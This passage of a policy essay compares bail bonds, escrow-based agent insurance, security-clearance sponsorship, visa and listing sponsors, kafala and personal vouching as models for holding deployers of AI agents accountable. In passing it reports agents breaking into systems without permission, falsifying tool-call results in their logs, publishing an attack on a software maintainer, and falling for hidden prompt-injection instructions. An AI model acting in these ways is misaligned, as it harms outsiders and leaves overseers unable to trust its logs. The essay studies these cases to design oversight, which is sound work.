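Clipper and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different counties by studying only Dallas County. Among 29,416 people booked into its jail in 2008, they also found that commercial bonds did better than the alternatives, including release to a public pretrial services agency. That agency was a weak competitor because it had only a handful of officers at the time.

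Two studies with stronger research designs examine money bail but don't really test sureties. In *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, Ouss and Stevenson (2022) studied a 2018 reform in Philadelphia that sharply cut the use of low cash bail without changing how many people stayed in jail. They found no sign that missed court dates or new crimes increased. Most of the people affected would have paid deposits of $500 or less or accepted supervision, and bond agents are relatively uncommon there. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) studied Kentucky, which bans commercial bail, and found that automatic release without bail raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points and cut hours in detention by 43 percent. Requiring small sums of a defendant's own money may therefore do little to prevent missed court dates, but neither study provides much evidence about the effect of a surety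 who goes looking for the defendant.

### Sureties that do not pay

The incentive works only if bail agents pay when their clients vanish. Sawyer (2022), of the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group that wants to end money bail, collected reports of serious problems with forfeited bonds from 28 states. Agents and insurers owed an estimated $26 million in Harris County, Texas, and more than $35 million in Dallas County, some of it decades old. Sawyer also lists a New Jersey inquiry which found that 1,836 forfeitures in 2013 were settled for an average of 12.5 percent of the bond. In California, one surety had about 1,500 forfeitures in each of two years, and the courts collected in 32 cases.

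Bail agents can often legally delay or avoid paying when a defendant misses a court date. Thirty-eight states give them a grace period, which lasts at least six months in ten of those states. If a court clerk in Utah omits a required detail from a notice or sends it late, the agent owes nothing. In North Carolina, an agent can ask the court to cancel a forfeiture and will succeed automatically unless somebody objects within 20 days. Agents can also recover money they have already paid, and in 2026 the Florida Legislature considered a bill to extend the period for doing so from two years to three. Some states can stop an agent who hasn't paid from writing new bonds, but officials often don't, and an agent can sometimes get around a ban by changing the company's name.

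A bail agent who brings every defendant back in time should pay nothing, so small payments don't prove that the system has failed. San Francisco collected only $128,727 while agents and others posted $317 million in bonds over two years, but most of those bonds were presumably for people who came to court or returned soon afterwards. Of Maryland's roughly $36 million in forfeitures in 2010, only about $300,000 remained unpaid, although the amount counted as settled included forfeitures that courts had cancelled. The New Jersey figures are stronger evidence of failure, because they cover money that agents owed after the chances to bring the defendant back had passed. Right on Crime (2026), a conservative group, also suspects uneven enforcement. It cites the chairman of Harris County's bail board, who thought forfeitures happened at most about 1 percent of the time.

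Sources also disagree about who catches the fugitives. Topo Padilla, president of a bail agents' association, told Law360 in *4 Takeaways From PPI's New Report On The Bail Industry* that agents track people down at their own expense. Helland and Tabarrok inferred from national estimates that bounty hunters catch almost all fugitives on surety bonds. But in Salt Lake County in 2015, according to Sawyer, agents brought back only 13 percent of the 928 surety clients who had missed court, and the police brought back the rest. If the police bring back most fugitives, it is harder to explain why surety clients return sooner. Relatives may persuade them, or agents may pass tips to the police. Agents may also choose clients who are easy to find. Sawyer reports that they turn away families who look too poor to cover a loss, and a family with a house to pledge probably also has local ties, which the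 Bureau's data leave out.

A bail agent who expects to pay a $10,000 bond in full has a reason to spend thousands of dollars finding the client. If he expects to settle for 12.5 percent, he has little reason to search, because the roughly $1,000 premium he has already collected covers most of the $1,250 he would owe. The client's relatives may still feel the full threat, since a mother who has pledged her house is unlikely to know how rarely the county collects. The evidence is consistent with families bearing most of the pressure and the surety bearing much less than its contract suggests. A surety with good collateral also has more reason to check whether a client can pay than whether he will behave. If companies had to buy bonds for AI agents, sureties might similarly prefer rich deployers to careful ones.

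### Putting the money down first

Counties struggle to collect partly because a bond agent usually gives the court only a written promise, whereas a defendant who pays cash bail hands over the money at the start. Escrow works like cash bail, in that someone deposits money with a third party, which releases it only when certain conditions are met.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) have built such a system for AI agents, described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. They point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms generally limit liability to twelve months of fees, and that a customer may need the provider's own logs to prove a claim. Those logs may also be unreliable. After OpenAI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, investigators found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had altered the results of their tool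 calls, which are requests by the model to do something outside itself, such as send an email or delete a file.

The provider, the company operating the agent, first makes a promise that a computer can check, such as that its email assistant will write only to people on a certain list. The rule is a function, φ(T; θ), where T is the log of what the agent did and θ holds the settings, here the name of the email tool and the permitted addresses. The same log and settings always give the same result. The provider also sets a payout, say 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency), and deposits a reserve, say 1 ether, which would cover ten successful claims. A program on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter, holds the money and stores a fingerprint of the rule and settings, so the provider can't quietly change the promise later. Hua and colleagues wrote five kinds of rule, covering permission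 for destructive actions, what the agent may touch, payments, who may receive data, and limits on frequency or amount.

While the agent works, software in its harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) records each tool call, its result and any approval by the user. After every record, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the whole log so far. It also signs a notice before each call, so the provider can't let the agent act and then leave the action out of the log. The full log stays with the provider because it may contain private information, but fingerprints go on the blockchain at intervals. If anyone changes or removes an old record, the log no longer matches the fingerprints.

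A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a challenge and posts a small bond of their own, which discourages groundless claims. The program sets the payout aside, and the provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which checks it against the fingerprints and runs the rule. If the agent broke the promise, the user gets the payout and the bond back; otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. A provider that sends nothing, or sends a log that doesn't match, loses automatically, which counters the bail agents' trick of waiting for someone else to miss a deadline. In one test, the provider deleted an offending action before the log reached the blockchain, and it lost the challenge only when the user had a signed fingerprint.

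### How many violations the rules catch

Hua and colleagues tested their rules on three sets of tasks in which agents did work such as banking, customer service and office tasks. The rules caught 451 of the 709 runs in which an agent broke a policy or fell for an attack (63.6 percent), and wrongly flagged 20 of the 298 runs with neither problem (6.7 percent). After the researchers changed the harness on two of the test sets to record information such as user approvals in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8 percent and the false positive rate to 7.4 percent.

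These averages combine very different results. More than half of the 709 cases came from AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, and there the rules caught over 90 percent. But at least one of those rules forbade messages containing the exact phishing link used in the attack, which a real provider wouldn't know in advance. In the other two test sets combined, the rules caught 52 of 282 violations (about 18 percent), rising to 167 (about 59 percent) when the records were better. The correct answers for those two sets came from a majority vote of three AI models, which agreed with human reviewers on 51 of the 60 runs they checked.

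The system covers only objective rules, because it pays out automatically and nobody is there to interpret them. It can cover "never send money to account 183509" but not "never send money to people I don't like." Even simple rules can need interpretation. In one false positive, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed in her address. The rule flagged the email because the address was in an ordinary sentence and not on the approved list. Harm that depends on meaning is even harder to cover. When an agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, a log could show what it published but not whether it was defamatory. The rules also can't check what happens inside a general-purpose tool. If an agent deletes files by typing a command, the log contains the command but not necessarily a list of what it deleted.

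Under this scheme, the provider sets aside its own money as a reserve to back its own promise. Despite the scheme's name, this is much closer to cash bail than to insurance or suretyship, because nobody pools risks and no third party promises to pay. The provider has a direct reason to prevent violations, but no surety examines it beforehand or makes up the difference if the reserve is too small. The provider chooses the size of the reserve, which must cover at least one payout. The payout is also fixed in advance, so it may be far from the user's actual loss. Hua and colleagues admit that a dishonest provider could trigger violations in its own sessions and pay the reserve back to itself, though this would damage its reputation. They also assume that the provider installs the recording software honestly.

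### Adding an underwriter

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a third party bears some of the risk. It separates the agent's fee from money that the agent has to handle before anyone can tell whether it did the job properly. The fee goes into escrow, and the provider gets it only if an evaluator finds that the work meets the agreement. For the other money, the user can buy protection from an underwriter, a party that judges a risk and accepts it for a price. In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges him $0.20 and asks the provider for $1 in collateral. If the agent loses the $10 in a way the policy covers, Andy gets it back, $1 from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter. If the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead at his own risk.

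This arrangement mixes insurance and suretyship. The user pays the premium, as with insurance, while the provider's collateral gives the underwriter some recourse. That recourse is more limited than in the builder's case, where the owners had promised to repay everything. The evaluator can apply whatever test the parties wrote into their agreement, which allows more judgment than a fixed rule but leaves more to argue about.

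*Quantifying Trust* simulates 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. When the underwriter estimated risks perfectly and charged only its expected loss, users bought protection for 45 percent of jobs and their average losses fell by 61 percent, but the underwriter became insolvent. When it charged twice its expected loss, it stayed solvent, but users bought protection for only 13 percent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 percent. An underwriter that missed every real risk covered 82 percent of jobs and lost a large amount of money. Failures also fell by 12 to 23 percent, depending on the price, because some providers refused to post collateral and their jobs never happened. The simulation's settings are illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts. It also gives each provider a fixed chance of failing, so it can't show whether having money at stake makes providers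 more careful.

### Would either design pay the supplier?

Verifiable agent insurance might well detect the $10 million break-in by the wholesaler's purchasing agent. A rule could list the systems the agent may enter, and the log would show if it entered another, provided that it used a tool that recorded where it went. But only the registered user of the session can file a challenge, and the payout goes to an address that the provider registered before the session started. If the wholesaler rents the agent, the wholesaler collects the money for damage to the supplier's business. If it runs the agent itself, the registered user is presumably its own employee. Like the neighbour with the broken wall, the supplier gets nothing in either case. It would also get nothing under *Quantifying Trust*, where the person who ordered the job files the claim and the protection covers money handed over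 for that job.

Older bonds show that this is a choice. American builders on public projects often post a payment bond as well, which lets unpaid subcontractors claim even though they have no contract with the surety or the town. An AI provider could similarly promise to pay anyone whose system its agent enters without permission. An ordinary guarantee would be weaker, because a surety for the wholesaler would owe nothing if the wholesaler had been careful and so wasn't liable. If the provider promises to pay whenever the log records a forbidden entry, it owes the money itself, and no court has to decide whether software can commit a wrong.

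The supplier would still need access to evidence. It has no signed fingerprints, because the software sends those to the user, and the log may contain the wholesaler's private business information. Someone would also have to calculate the loss, since a fixed payout suits a misdirected email better than a ruined order book. Finally, money would have to be available to pay the claim. To guarantee $10 million through escrow, the provider must lock up $10 million, perhaps for years, for a loss that will probably never happen. A surety can make the same guarantee for a small yearly premium, but the supplier has to rely on the surety to pay.

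## Security clearances and other permissions that require a sponsor

Governments rely heavily on organisations that sponsor others for security clearances, even though these sponsors, unlike sureties, promise no money. A sponsor puts a person or company forward, watches them afterwards and reports anything worrying. If it does this badly, it risks losing its own access to secrets and the contracts that depend on that access.

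### How an American clearance works

A private company in the United States needs a clearance before its staff can see classified information. The rules are in part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company can't apply for itself and must be sponsored by either a government agency with classified work to award or a contractor that already has a clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles these requests for the Pentagon. According to its guide for sponsors, *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External*, DCSA checks that the company has a legitimate need for classified information to do a particular job. The government also looks at the company's record of honest dealing and its foreign owners, and the company must have a senior manager, a security officer and an insider-threat official who all hold clearances.

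Suppose a cleared software company wants one of its engineers to work on a secret radar project. The company decides whether he needs access and submits his name, investigators working for the government check his background, and a government official decides whether he gets access. Even if he is approved, the company may show him only what he needs for the job, and nothing above its own clearance level. It may not put forward more people than the work requires or build up a "cache of cleared employees". It also can't put forward a subcontractor's staff, presumably because the subcontractor is the one that sees them every day.

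The government's own checks can be thin. The Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013) reports that an investigation for a contractor's Secret clearance cost $210, compared with $3,959 for Top Secret, and that the government repeated it only every ten years. It also reports that officials made about 850,000 clearance decisions a year and denied or revoked about 10,500 clearances, and that assessors rated 31 percent of the investigations as inadequate or incomplete. An employer will often learn of a problem long before the next investigation, so the system depends on the employer reporting it.

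eCFR's *Reporting requirements* sets out what a contractor has to report. It must pass on adverse information about any cleared employee, even one who has since left, but may not report "rumor or innuendo". The employee generally can't sue it for defamation over a report that the rules require. It must also report suspicious approaches to its staff, changes in its own ownership, and any loss of classified material, including who was responsible and how it disciplined them. Contractors and subcontractors have to report on each other too, so a small firm can't count on its larger customer to keep quiet.

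A contractor that neglects these duties faces increasingly severe penalties. The government can first invalidate its clearance, which stops it from bidding for new classified work but lets it finish existing contracts if the customer agrees. If the company can't or won't protect classified information, the government can revoke the clearance, and the company must then give up all its classified material. These penalties are serious threats to a business that depends on government contracts, but neither compensates people harmed by a cleared employee.

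In one unusual case, the sponsor must formally accept the risk. An agency can request a limited clearance for a company that will work on a single, narrowly defined contract. It must explain why the need is compelling and sign an acceptance of the risk that comes with limiting the clearance. The signature records an official's decision but doesn't oblige the agency to compensate anybody.

British government guidance follows much the same pattern. People can't apply for national security vetting without an organisation to sponsor them. A central body, United Kingdom Security Vetting, carries out the checks. The sponsor is then responsible for what the guidance calls aftercare, which includes watching for changes in a person's circumstances and passing on concerns. In Britain, as in America, the sponsor mainly risks its own standing and access.

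### What the Navy Yard shooter's employer knew

On 16 September 2013, Aaron Alexis, a computer technician with a Secret clearance, used a valid pass to enter a building at the Washington Navy Yard. He had a sawn-off shotgun in his bag. He killed twelve people and wounded four before police shot him dead. Alexis worked for The Experts, a subcontractor of HP Enterprise Services, which had a large computing contract with the Navy.

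*McCullough v. HP Enterprise Services, LLC et al* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, gives the most detailed account of what the two companies knew. The account comes from the families' complaints, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage, but the complaints relied heavily on the Navy's investigation. Six weeks before the shooting, while on assignment in Newport, Rhode Island, Alexis told The Experts' travel coordinator that three people had followed him between hotels, were talking about him through the walls, and were pinning him to his bed with an ultrasonic device. She told the hotel's desk clerk she was afraid he might harm someone. The police came and found that he had taken his bed apart to look for someone underneath it and had taped a microphone to the ceiling.

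That night, the security officer at The Experts cancelled Alexis's access to the Newport site, and the next day recorded that he no longer needed classified information. The company's human resources director tried to get the police reports but contacted the wrong police department. On 9 August, the director phoned Alexis's mother, who said that he had been paranoid for a long time and needed treatment. The managers met and decided he should rest. They didn't report him to the government, because they thought the information was "based on rumor and innuendo" and that a report might violate his privacy. The security officer restored his access the same afternoon, and by the following Monday he was at work in Virginia. A week later the company sent him back to Newport. The Navy Yard was his fifth assignment after the episode.

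HP also knew some of this and did not report it either. One of its supervisors had let Alexis stay in her hotel room after he said that people were following him, and she twice described his behaviour to her superior.

The rule against reporting rumours protects employees from malicious gossip, but it also gave the managers a respectable reason to say nothing. They had more than rumour, because their own staff had heard Alexis describe the ultrasonic device and his mother had confirmed that he was ill. They could have reported him without deciding whether he was dangerous, which was the government's job. But they might then have lost a technician whom they could send to another site on Monday.

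### What the reviews blamed

The U.S. Navy's *Report of the Investigation into the Fatal Shooting Incident* (2013) found that both companies had broken their contractual duty to report. It concluded that the chain of events leading to the shooting would have been interrupted if they had followed the rules. It also criticised parts of the Navy, including an office that had granted Alexis's clearance without resolving gaps in his file and a squadron that hadn't reported his misconduct as a sailor. It said only that the chain "may have been interrupted" without those failures.

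This seems a little too certain about the contractors. A report on 9 August would have prevented the shooting only if officials had read it, judged it serious and withdrawn Alexis's access within about five weeks. The Department of Defense's more cautious review listed the employer's silence as a failure but said that the clearance process was neither equipped nor designed to prevent this kind of violence. A clearance is supposed to establish whether someone can keep secrets, but the building pass that came with it also let Alexis walk past the guards.

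The employer had also relied on other people's checks. Alexis left the Navy with an honourable discharge and a valid clearance, so The Experts hired him after a drug test, a driving record check and a search for criminal convictions. The company had no access to records of his disciplinary problems in the Navy. When the reviewers asked why the Navy hadn't put his arrests and punishment into the clearance database, an official replied, "We like to give people the benefit of the doubt." The House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014) counted 450 police departments that didn't cooperate fully with federal background investigators, including Seattle's, whose officers had arrested Alexis in 2004 for allegedly shooting out the tyres of a construction worker's car. Everyone who dealt with Alexis could be reassured that someone else had already cleared him.

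The Pentagon's main remedy was to depend less on the sponsor. Its review recommended continuous evaluation, or automated checks of cleared people's records between investigations. In DVIDS's *Hagel Details New Security Actions After Navy Yard Shooting*, the Navy secretary promised to adopt it as quickly as possible. The checks might well have found an arrest, but they probably wouldn't have found what Alexis told the travel coordinator unless someone at the company had written it down and reported it.

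HP punished The Experts faster than any court did. CRN's *HP Fires Solution Provider The Experts Following Navy Yard Shooting* reports that HP ended the contract because it had "lost confidence" in the company. According to Voice Media Group's *FTL Company That Employed Navy Yard Shooter Loses Contract, Lays Off*, The Experts had revenue of about $60 million a year, roughly half of it from HP, and laid off 250 workers. Few of those workers can have had any part in the decision on 9 August, and the money HP stopped paying didn't go to the families. According to the Navy, HP had also failed to report Alexis, but HP was the customer.

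### What the families could sue for

Survivors and families of the dead brought nine related lawsuits, and in September 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer decided which of their claims could go forward. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had broken the clearance rules by not reporting Alexis. American courts sometimes treat the breach of a safety rule as negligence in itself, but only if the rule exists to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Collyer held that the government had written the clearance rules to protect classified information, not to prevent workplace murders, and dismissed the claims based on them. The plaintiffs couldn't rely on the contracts between the Navy, HP and The Experts either, because the victims weren't parties to them or intended beneficiaries.

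She also rejected vicarious liability. Alexis's job was to update computers, and he wasn't trying to serve his employer when he opened fire. The negligent hiring claims failed because the companies had done the required checks and found nothing.

The claims of negligent retention and supervision survived. The judge refused to infer from mental illness alone that Alexis was likely to be violent, warning that this would discourage employers from hiring people who are ill. But he had also been angry with a stranger at an airport, a colleague had feared he would hurt someone, and a police officer had passed on a warning in case he escalated. Together, she wrote, these facts "barely" made the claims plausible. Courthouse News' *Employers On the Hook for Navy Yard Massacre* reports that she refused HP's request to reconsider. In *Levitas et al v. HP Enterprise Services, LLC et al* (2017), a ruling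 on suits by six more workers, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia allowed only the same two kinds of claim to proceed. Stanley's *Navy Yard Shooting Victims Must Propose Damages By April* (2018) reports that by February 2018 the families were due to submit their damages demands.

A clearance sponsor may therefore have to pay victims, but for its own carelessness as an employer and not because it was the sponsor. If The Experts had sponsored Alexis without employing or controlling him, the families would have had a much weaker case. Like the neighbour whose wall the bonded builder knocked down, they would have been relying on an arrangement that existed for someone else's benefit.

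### Sponsors for visas and for stock listings

A British employer usually needs a sponsor licence from the Home Office to bring in a foreign worker, and so does a university that wants foreign students. The sponsor issues a certificate that the person uses to apply for a visa, keeps records, and tells the Home Office if the person doesn't turn up. The Home Office can downgrade, suspend or revoke the licence of a sponsor that fails in these duties.

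In August 2012, the UK Border Agency revoked London Metropolitan University's licence to sponsor foreign students. The immigration minister said that more than a quarter of a sample of 101 students had no permission to be in the country, and that the university wasn't monitoring attendance properly. More than 2,000 foreign students needed another sponsor, including many who had done nothing wrong. A court later allowed many of them to continue for the time being, and the university got a licence back in 2013. Students halfway through a degree arguably lost more than the university, which lost fees and a good deal of its reputation.

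Between July 2022 and December 2024, the Home Office revoked more than 470 sponsor licences in the care sector, and over 39,000 workers had been associated with those sponsors. A worker whose sponsor loses its licence normally has about 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the UK. The threat of revocation is meant to discipline employers, but a worker who reports abuse may lose their own visa as a result.

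Hong Kong can fine a sponsor as well as revoke its licence. A company that wants to list its shares there must appoint a sponsor, usually an investment bank, to check that what the company tells investors is true. Hontex, a fabric maker from mainland China, listed in December 2009 and raised about HK$1 billion. The Securities and Futures Commission, Hong Kong's market regulator, found that Hontex's prospectus greatly overstated its business. In 2012, the commission fined Hontex's sponsor, Mega Capital, HK$42 million for poor checks and revoked its licence to advise on corporate finance.

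The investors got money back from Hontex, not from its sponsor, Mega Capital. The regulator had gone to court early enough to freeze most of what Hontex had raised, and Hontex then had to offer to buy back shares from about 7,700 investors for up to HK$1.03 billion. Mega Capital's HK$42 million fine went to the government. If Hontex had already spent the money and the regulator had been free to give the fine to investors, it would have covered about 4 percent of the buyback.

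In 2019, the commission fined UBS HK$375 million over its work on several listings and barred it from acting as a sponsor for a year. A bank of its size could afford the fine, but a year without new listings also sends clients to competitors. A suspension has an advantage over a fine because the bank can't treat it as just another cost of a profitable deal.

### Kafala and the sponsor with too much power

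Kafala, a system of labour sponsorship in the Gulf states, Jordan and Lebanon, risks giving sponsors too much power, whereas the sponsors described so far mostly had too little reason to act. A migrant worker's right to live in the country depends on one employer, the *kafeel*. In the strict form of kafala, the worker can't change jobs without the employer's consent and in some countries has needed it even to go home. If a worker leaves the job, the employer can also report them for absconding, which exposes the worker to arrest and deportation.

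If a maid who has worked for a family for six months without pay complains, her employer, who is also her sponsor, can cancel her residence permit. If she leaves, the employer can report her to the police, who will probably hear the employer's version first. She may also owe money to the recruiter who found her the job. The state has given the employer the job of monitoring her, with hardly any oversight. Human rights organisations have documented unpaid wages, confiscated passports and forced labour under these conditions for many years.

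Several governments have loosened the system. Qatar largely abolished exit permits between 2018 and 2020 and in 2020 let workers change jobs without their employer's permission, although workers' groups report that false accusations of absconding have continued. The United Arab Emirates had made a narrower change in 2011, when it let workers whose contracts had ended move to a new employer without the old one's approval. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang studied payroll records and found that the earnings of workers already in the country rose after the change. These workers also became more likely to stay with their existing employer, mainly because fewer of them left the country. However, firms hired fewer new migrants and paid them less. Employers had evidently been using their power over visas to hold down wages, a use unrelated to preventing misconduct.

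### When it makes sense to rely on a gatekeeper

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the standard account of when the law should use sponsors like these. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant, for example, can refuse to sign a fraudulent company's accounts. He thought such liability was likely to work only under four conditions. The misconduct must be serious and hard to deter by punishing the wrongdoer. The gatekeeper must not already have enough reason of its own to prevent the misconduct. The gatekeeper must be able to stop it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or who else the wrongdoer could turn to. Legal rules must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

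Clearances easily meet the first condition. A spy may already have left the country, and no punishment would have deterred Alexis, who went to the Navy Yard apparently expecting to die. Punishment also works poorly against the people behind a false prospectus if they and their assets are abroad. Visas meet the condition less well, because the government can remove people who break the rules, though it has to find them first. Kafala meets it least well, because leaving a bad employer isn't serious misconduct and ordinary law can deal with a worker who steals.

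The second condition is about what gatekeepers would do without legal pressure. The Experts earned money from sending technicians to sites, London Metropolitan earned fees from its students, and Mega Capital was working for the company it was supposed to check. All three had some reputation to protect, but none could be relied on to turn business away. A kafeel, by contrast, would stop workers from leaving even without legal pressure.

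A gatekeeper's power to stop misconduct depends partly on whether the wrongdoer can go elsewhere. Van Loo (2020) points out in *The New Gatekeepers* that a company can replace a strict auditor with another. He contrasts this with large firms that regulators have ordered to police their own suppliers and partners, such as an oil company that must audit the operators of its offshore platforms. These firms are the customers, and a supplier or partner can be ruined if it loses their business. A listing sponsor resembles the auditor, since a company that one bank rejects can try another. HP was in the stronger position, because it could have kept The Experts' technician off the contract with a phone call. The Experts could also have kept the technician off, and did so for two days. A visa sponsor can refuse a certificate beforehand, but once someone has arrived and disappeared, it can do little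 except report them.

Kraakman's last condition, detection at a reasonable cost, seems easier to meet for clearances and visas. A university can easily take attendance, and The Experts had the relevant facts within three days. Checking a prospectus takes far more work, because a bank may have to visit factories and interview customers whom the company has coached. But the managers at The Experts knew about the episode and kept it to themselves, so better monitoring would have achieved very little. They needed a stronger reason to report, or less freedom to decide what counted as rumour.

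### A clearance for an AI agent

Suppose a naval shipyard wants to let the wholesaler's purchasing agent place orders in its parts system, which also contains maintenance schedules useful to an enemy. The shipyard could treat the agent somewhat like a contractor's employee.

The wholesaler would be the sponsor, because it wants the access and can see what the agent does from day to day. It would have to show which task the agent needs the system for, and it couldn't ask for more access than it has itself. The ban on keeping a cache of cleared employees would also work well for agents. A company can create a thousand copies of an agent for very little money, so it should have to account for each working login and shouldn't keep spares. An employee's name in the "sponsor" field of an identity system would give the shipyard someone to call, but it wouldn't show that anyone had checked the agent.

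The shipyard should choose the testing firm or do the testing itself, and it should make the final decision. If the wholesaler picks and pays the firm, it can switch to a more lenient one next time, which is the weakness Van Loo finds in auditors. The shipyard should also be wary of approvals carried over from earlier vetting. A deployer could rely on tests that the developer ran on an earlier version of the model or for a different job, just as The Experts relied on Alexis's Navy clearance. Even from a good test, the shipyard learns less about software than it learns about a person from an investigation, because a developer can change the model overnight.

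The reporting rule should leave the wholesaler less discretion than The Experts had. Instead of asking for "adverse information", it could list events that the wholesaler must report within a day, whether or not it thinks they matter:

- the agent tries a password or enters a system that nobody assigned to it
- it works around a restriction or carries on after an instruction to stop
- part of its activity log is missing or altered
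- the developer or the wholesaler changes the model, its tools or its permissions

The managers' stated reasons for silence in August 2013 wouldn't apply to software, which has no privacy to violate and can't sue for defamation. The wholesaler might still keep quiet to protect its contract, or because its agreement with the developer forbids it to discuss faults. A partial answer, based on the clearance rules, is to make both companies report on each other and to void any contract term that stops them. Cleared workers can also call a government hotline without going through their employer. An outsider such as the supplier should have an equivalent way to report. Under kafala the authorities heard mainly from the sponsor, and a deployer that holds the only logs would have a similar advantage.

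Access should end automatically when the task does, just as the government terminates a clearance that is no longer needed. An agent should be suspended as soon as an event is reported, and the shipyard should decide when to restore it, so that the wholesaler can't do so on its own, as The Experts did. If the wholesaler repeatedly fails to report events, the shipyard could first refuse any new agents from it and then shut out its existing ones. The shipyard would need some way to keep ordering parts in the meantime, or it might hesitate to carry out the threat.

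This arrangement satisfies Kraakman's conditions fairly well. Nobody can deter the software by punishing it, the wholesaler saves money by keeping the agent running, and the shipyard can cut off a login in seconds. Detection is the most doubtful condition, because someone has to read the logs or build a tool to do it.

But it would pay nothing to the supplier if the agent used what it found in the shipyard's system to break into the supplier's. The supplier would have to prove that the wholesaler had been careless, and the Navy Yard rulings suggest that breaking a reporting rule meant to protect secrets might not be enough. If the people who write access rules for AI agents want outsiders to be able to use those rules in court, they should say explicitly that the rules exist to protect outsiders too. They could also require a bond that names outsiders as beneficiaries, because a sponsor that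 has just lost its largest contract may have little money left.

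## Personal vouching with reputation at stake

A bail agent can lose money and a clearance sponsor can lose contracts. Someone who vouches for a friend often risks little except other people's good opinion, yet lenders and employers have long relied on such people. Vouching might work in two ways. The voucher may know things about the friend that an outsider can't easily find out, and so recommend only people who will turn out well. Economists call this selection. Or the voucher may be able to make the friend behave, by reminding him, helping him or making his life unpleasant, which economists call enforcement.

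A scheme that relies on selection needs the voucher to have something at stake only while choosing whom to recommend. If it relies on enforcement, the voucher must have something at stake for as long as the risk lasts, and must keep some influence over the person they recommended. Ordinary records rarely show which mechanism is at work, because either could explain why recommended borrowers repay more often.

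### Choosing well or pressing hard

Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, separated the two with an experiment at a small-loans company in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. The company gave each approved borrower one card to pass to a friend, and the borrower could earn a bonus of 100 rand (about $12). It told some borrowers, picked at random, that they would get the bonus if the friend's loan was approved. It told the others they would get it only if the friend repaid on time, which gave them a reason to pick someone reliable.

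Once it had approved a friend's loan, the company phoned the borrower who had made the referral. Half of those waiting for repayment got their 100 rand at once, so they had no further reason to care. Half of those who had already earned the bonus heard that they would get another 100 rand if the friend repaid. The company gave out 4,408 cards and approved 245 of the friends. It later wrote off these shares of their loans:

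| | Chose a friend for approval | Chose a friend for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to gain from repayment after the call | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Bonus if the friend repaid | 4.7% | 9.2% |

Across all four groups, having a repayment bonus in place after the loan was made cut write-offs by about 10 percentage points. Write-offs were 4 points higher when people chose borrowers with repayment in mind, but with so few loans the true effect could plausibly be anything from 4 points lower to 12 points higher, so selection may still have a modest benefit.

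The referrers probably didn't just hand their bonus to the friend, because the improvement was worth about 500 rand on an average loan and the bonus was only 100. They also seem to have tried to choose well, since those who expected to be paid for repayment referred fewer relatives and more workmates and fellow churchgoers. The company may have known as much as the referrers did, because South Africa has good credit records. Bryan and colleagues also mention a hiring experiment in India in which referrals did bring in better workers, so selection may help more where the person deciding has less information.

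Garment factories in Bangladesh also seem to use enforcement, with the voucher's own pay at stake. Heath (2012), in *Why do Firms Hire using Referrals?*, surveyed more than 900 garment workers near Dhaka. About a third had got their current job through someone already at the factory, usually a relative. A factory can reward a good machinist with a rise, but it has little way to punish a bad one who already earns close to the minimum wage of $22 a month and can easily move to another factory. If her aunt recommended her, the factory can hold back the aunt's rise instead. The aunt then has a reason to monitor her niece's work, and can expect her niece to make up for the lost rise later.

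To test this, Heath compared the wages of workers who lived in the same family compound. When one worker's wage rose by 10 percent, the other's rose by about 1.2 percent more if one had referred the other than if they only worked at the same factory. This was also true of pairs on different production teams, so a good month on a shared team could not fully explain it. The result fell slightly short of statistical significance when she allowed for workers using the same kind of machine.

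Her other results fit selection poorly. The wages of referred workers spread out more over time than those of other workers. If factories learned from referrals who was good, the opposite should happen, because they would have more left to learn about workers hired without one. Referred workers also started with about eight months' less schooling and seven months' less experience than their colleagues, and after a year their pay had risen 4.6 percentage points more than that of similar workers without a referral. Only 7 percent of workers said they knew someone they wouldn't refer because she would be a bad worker. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because it rests on remembered wages and on an unwritten understanding between factories and families. Workers did describe that understanding, though, and said they feared making the person who had referred them look bad.

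### When lenders remove the liability

In group lending, every borrower vouches for the others. At the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines, women with small businesses borrowed in groups of five, and if one didn't pay, the other four had to. If they couldn't, the whole lending centre, typically 15 to 30 women at the start, was responsible. For *Group versus Individual Liability*, Giné and Karlan (2009) worked with the bank to abolish this rule in randomly chosen centres on the island of Leyte. The women already borrowing there had joined when members still had a reason to choose one another carefully, so any rise in default among them would show how much shared liability had been preventing default after the loan was made.

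Default didn't rise over three years. The chance that a borrower still owed money 30 days after the loan was due fell by an estimated 1.1 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 2.2.

This result may not contradict the South African one, because the bank had removed only one source of pressure. The women still met every week, paid in front of their neighbours, and wanted another loan. Default was also very low to begin with. In South Africa, the person who had made the referral had little reason to get involved until the company offered one. The women in Leyte watched each other less once they were no longer liable, and knew less about who had missed payments, but apparently the watching hadn't been preventing much default.

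The exception was women with weaker ties to the rest of their centre, who had more trouble repaying after the change than similar women who were still liable for each other. Giné and Karlan suggest that these women had less to lose from being seen to default. If so, a formal penalty makes the most difference among people who barely know each other, as is usual online.

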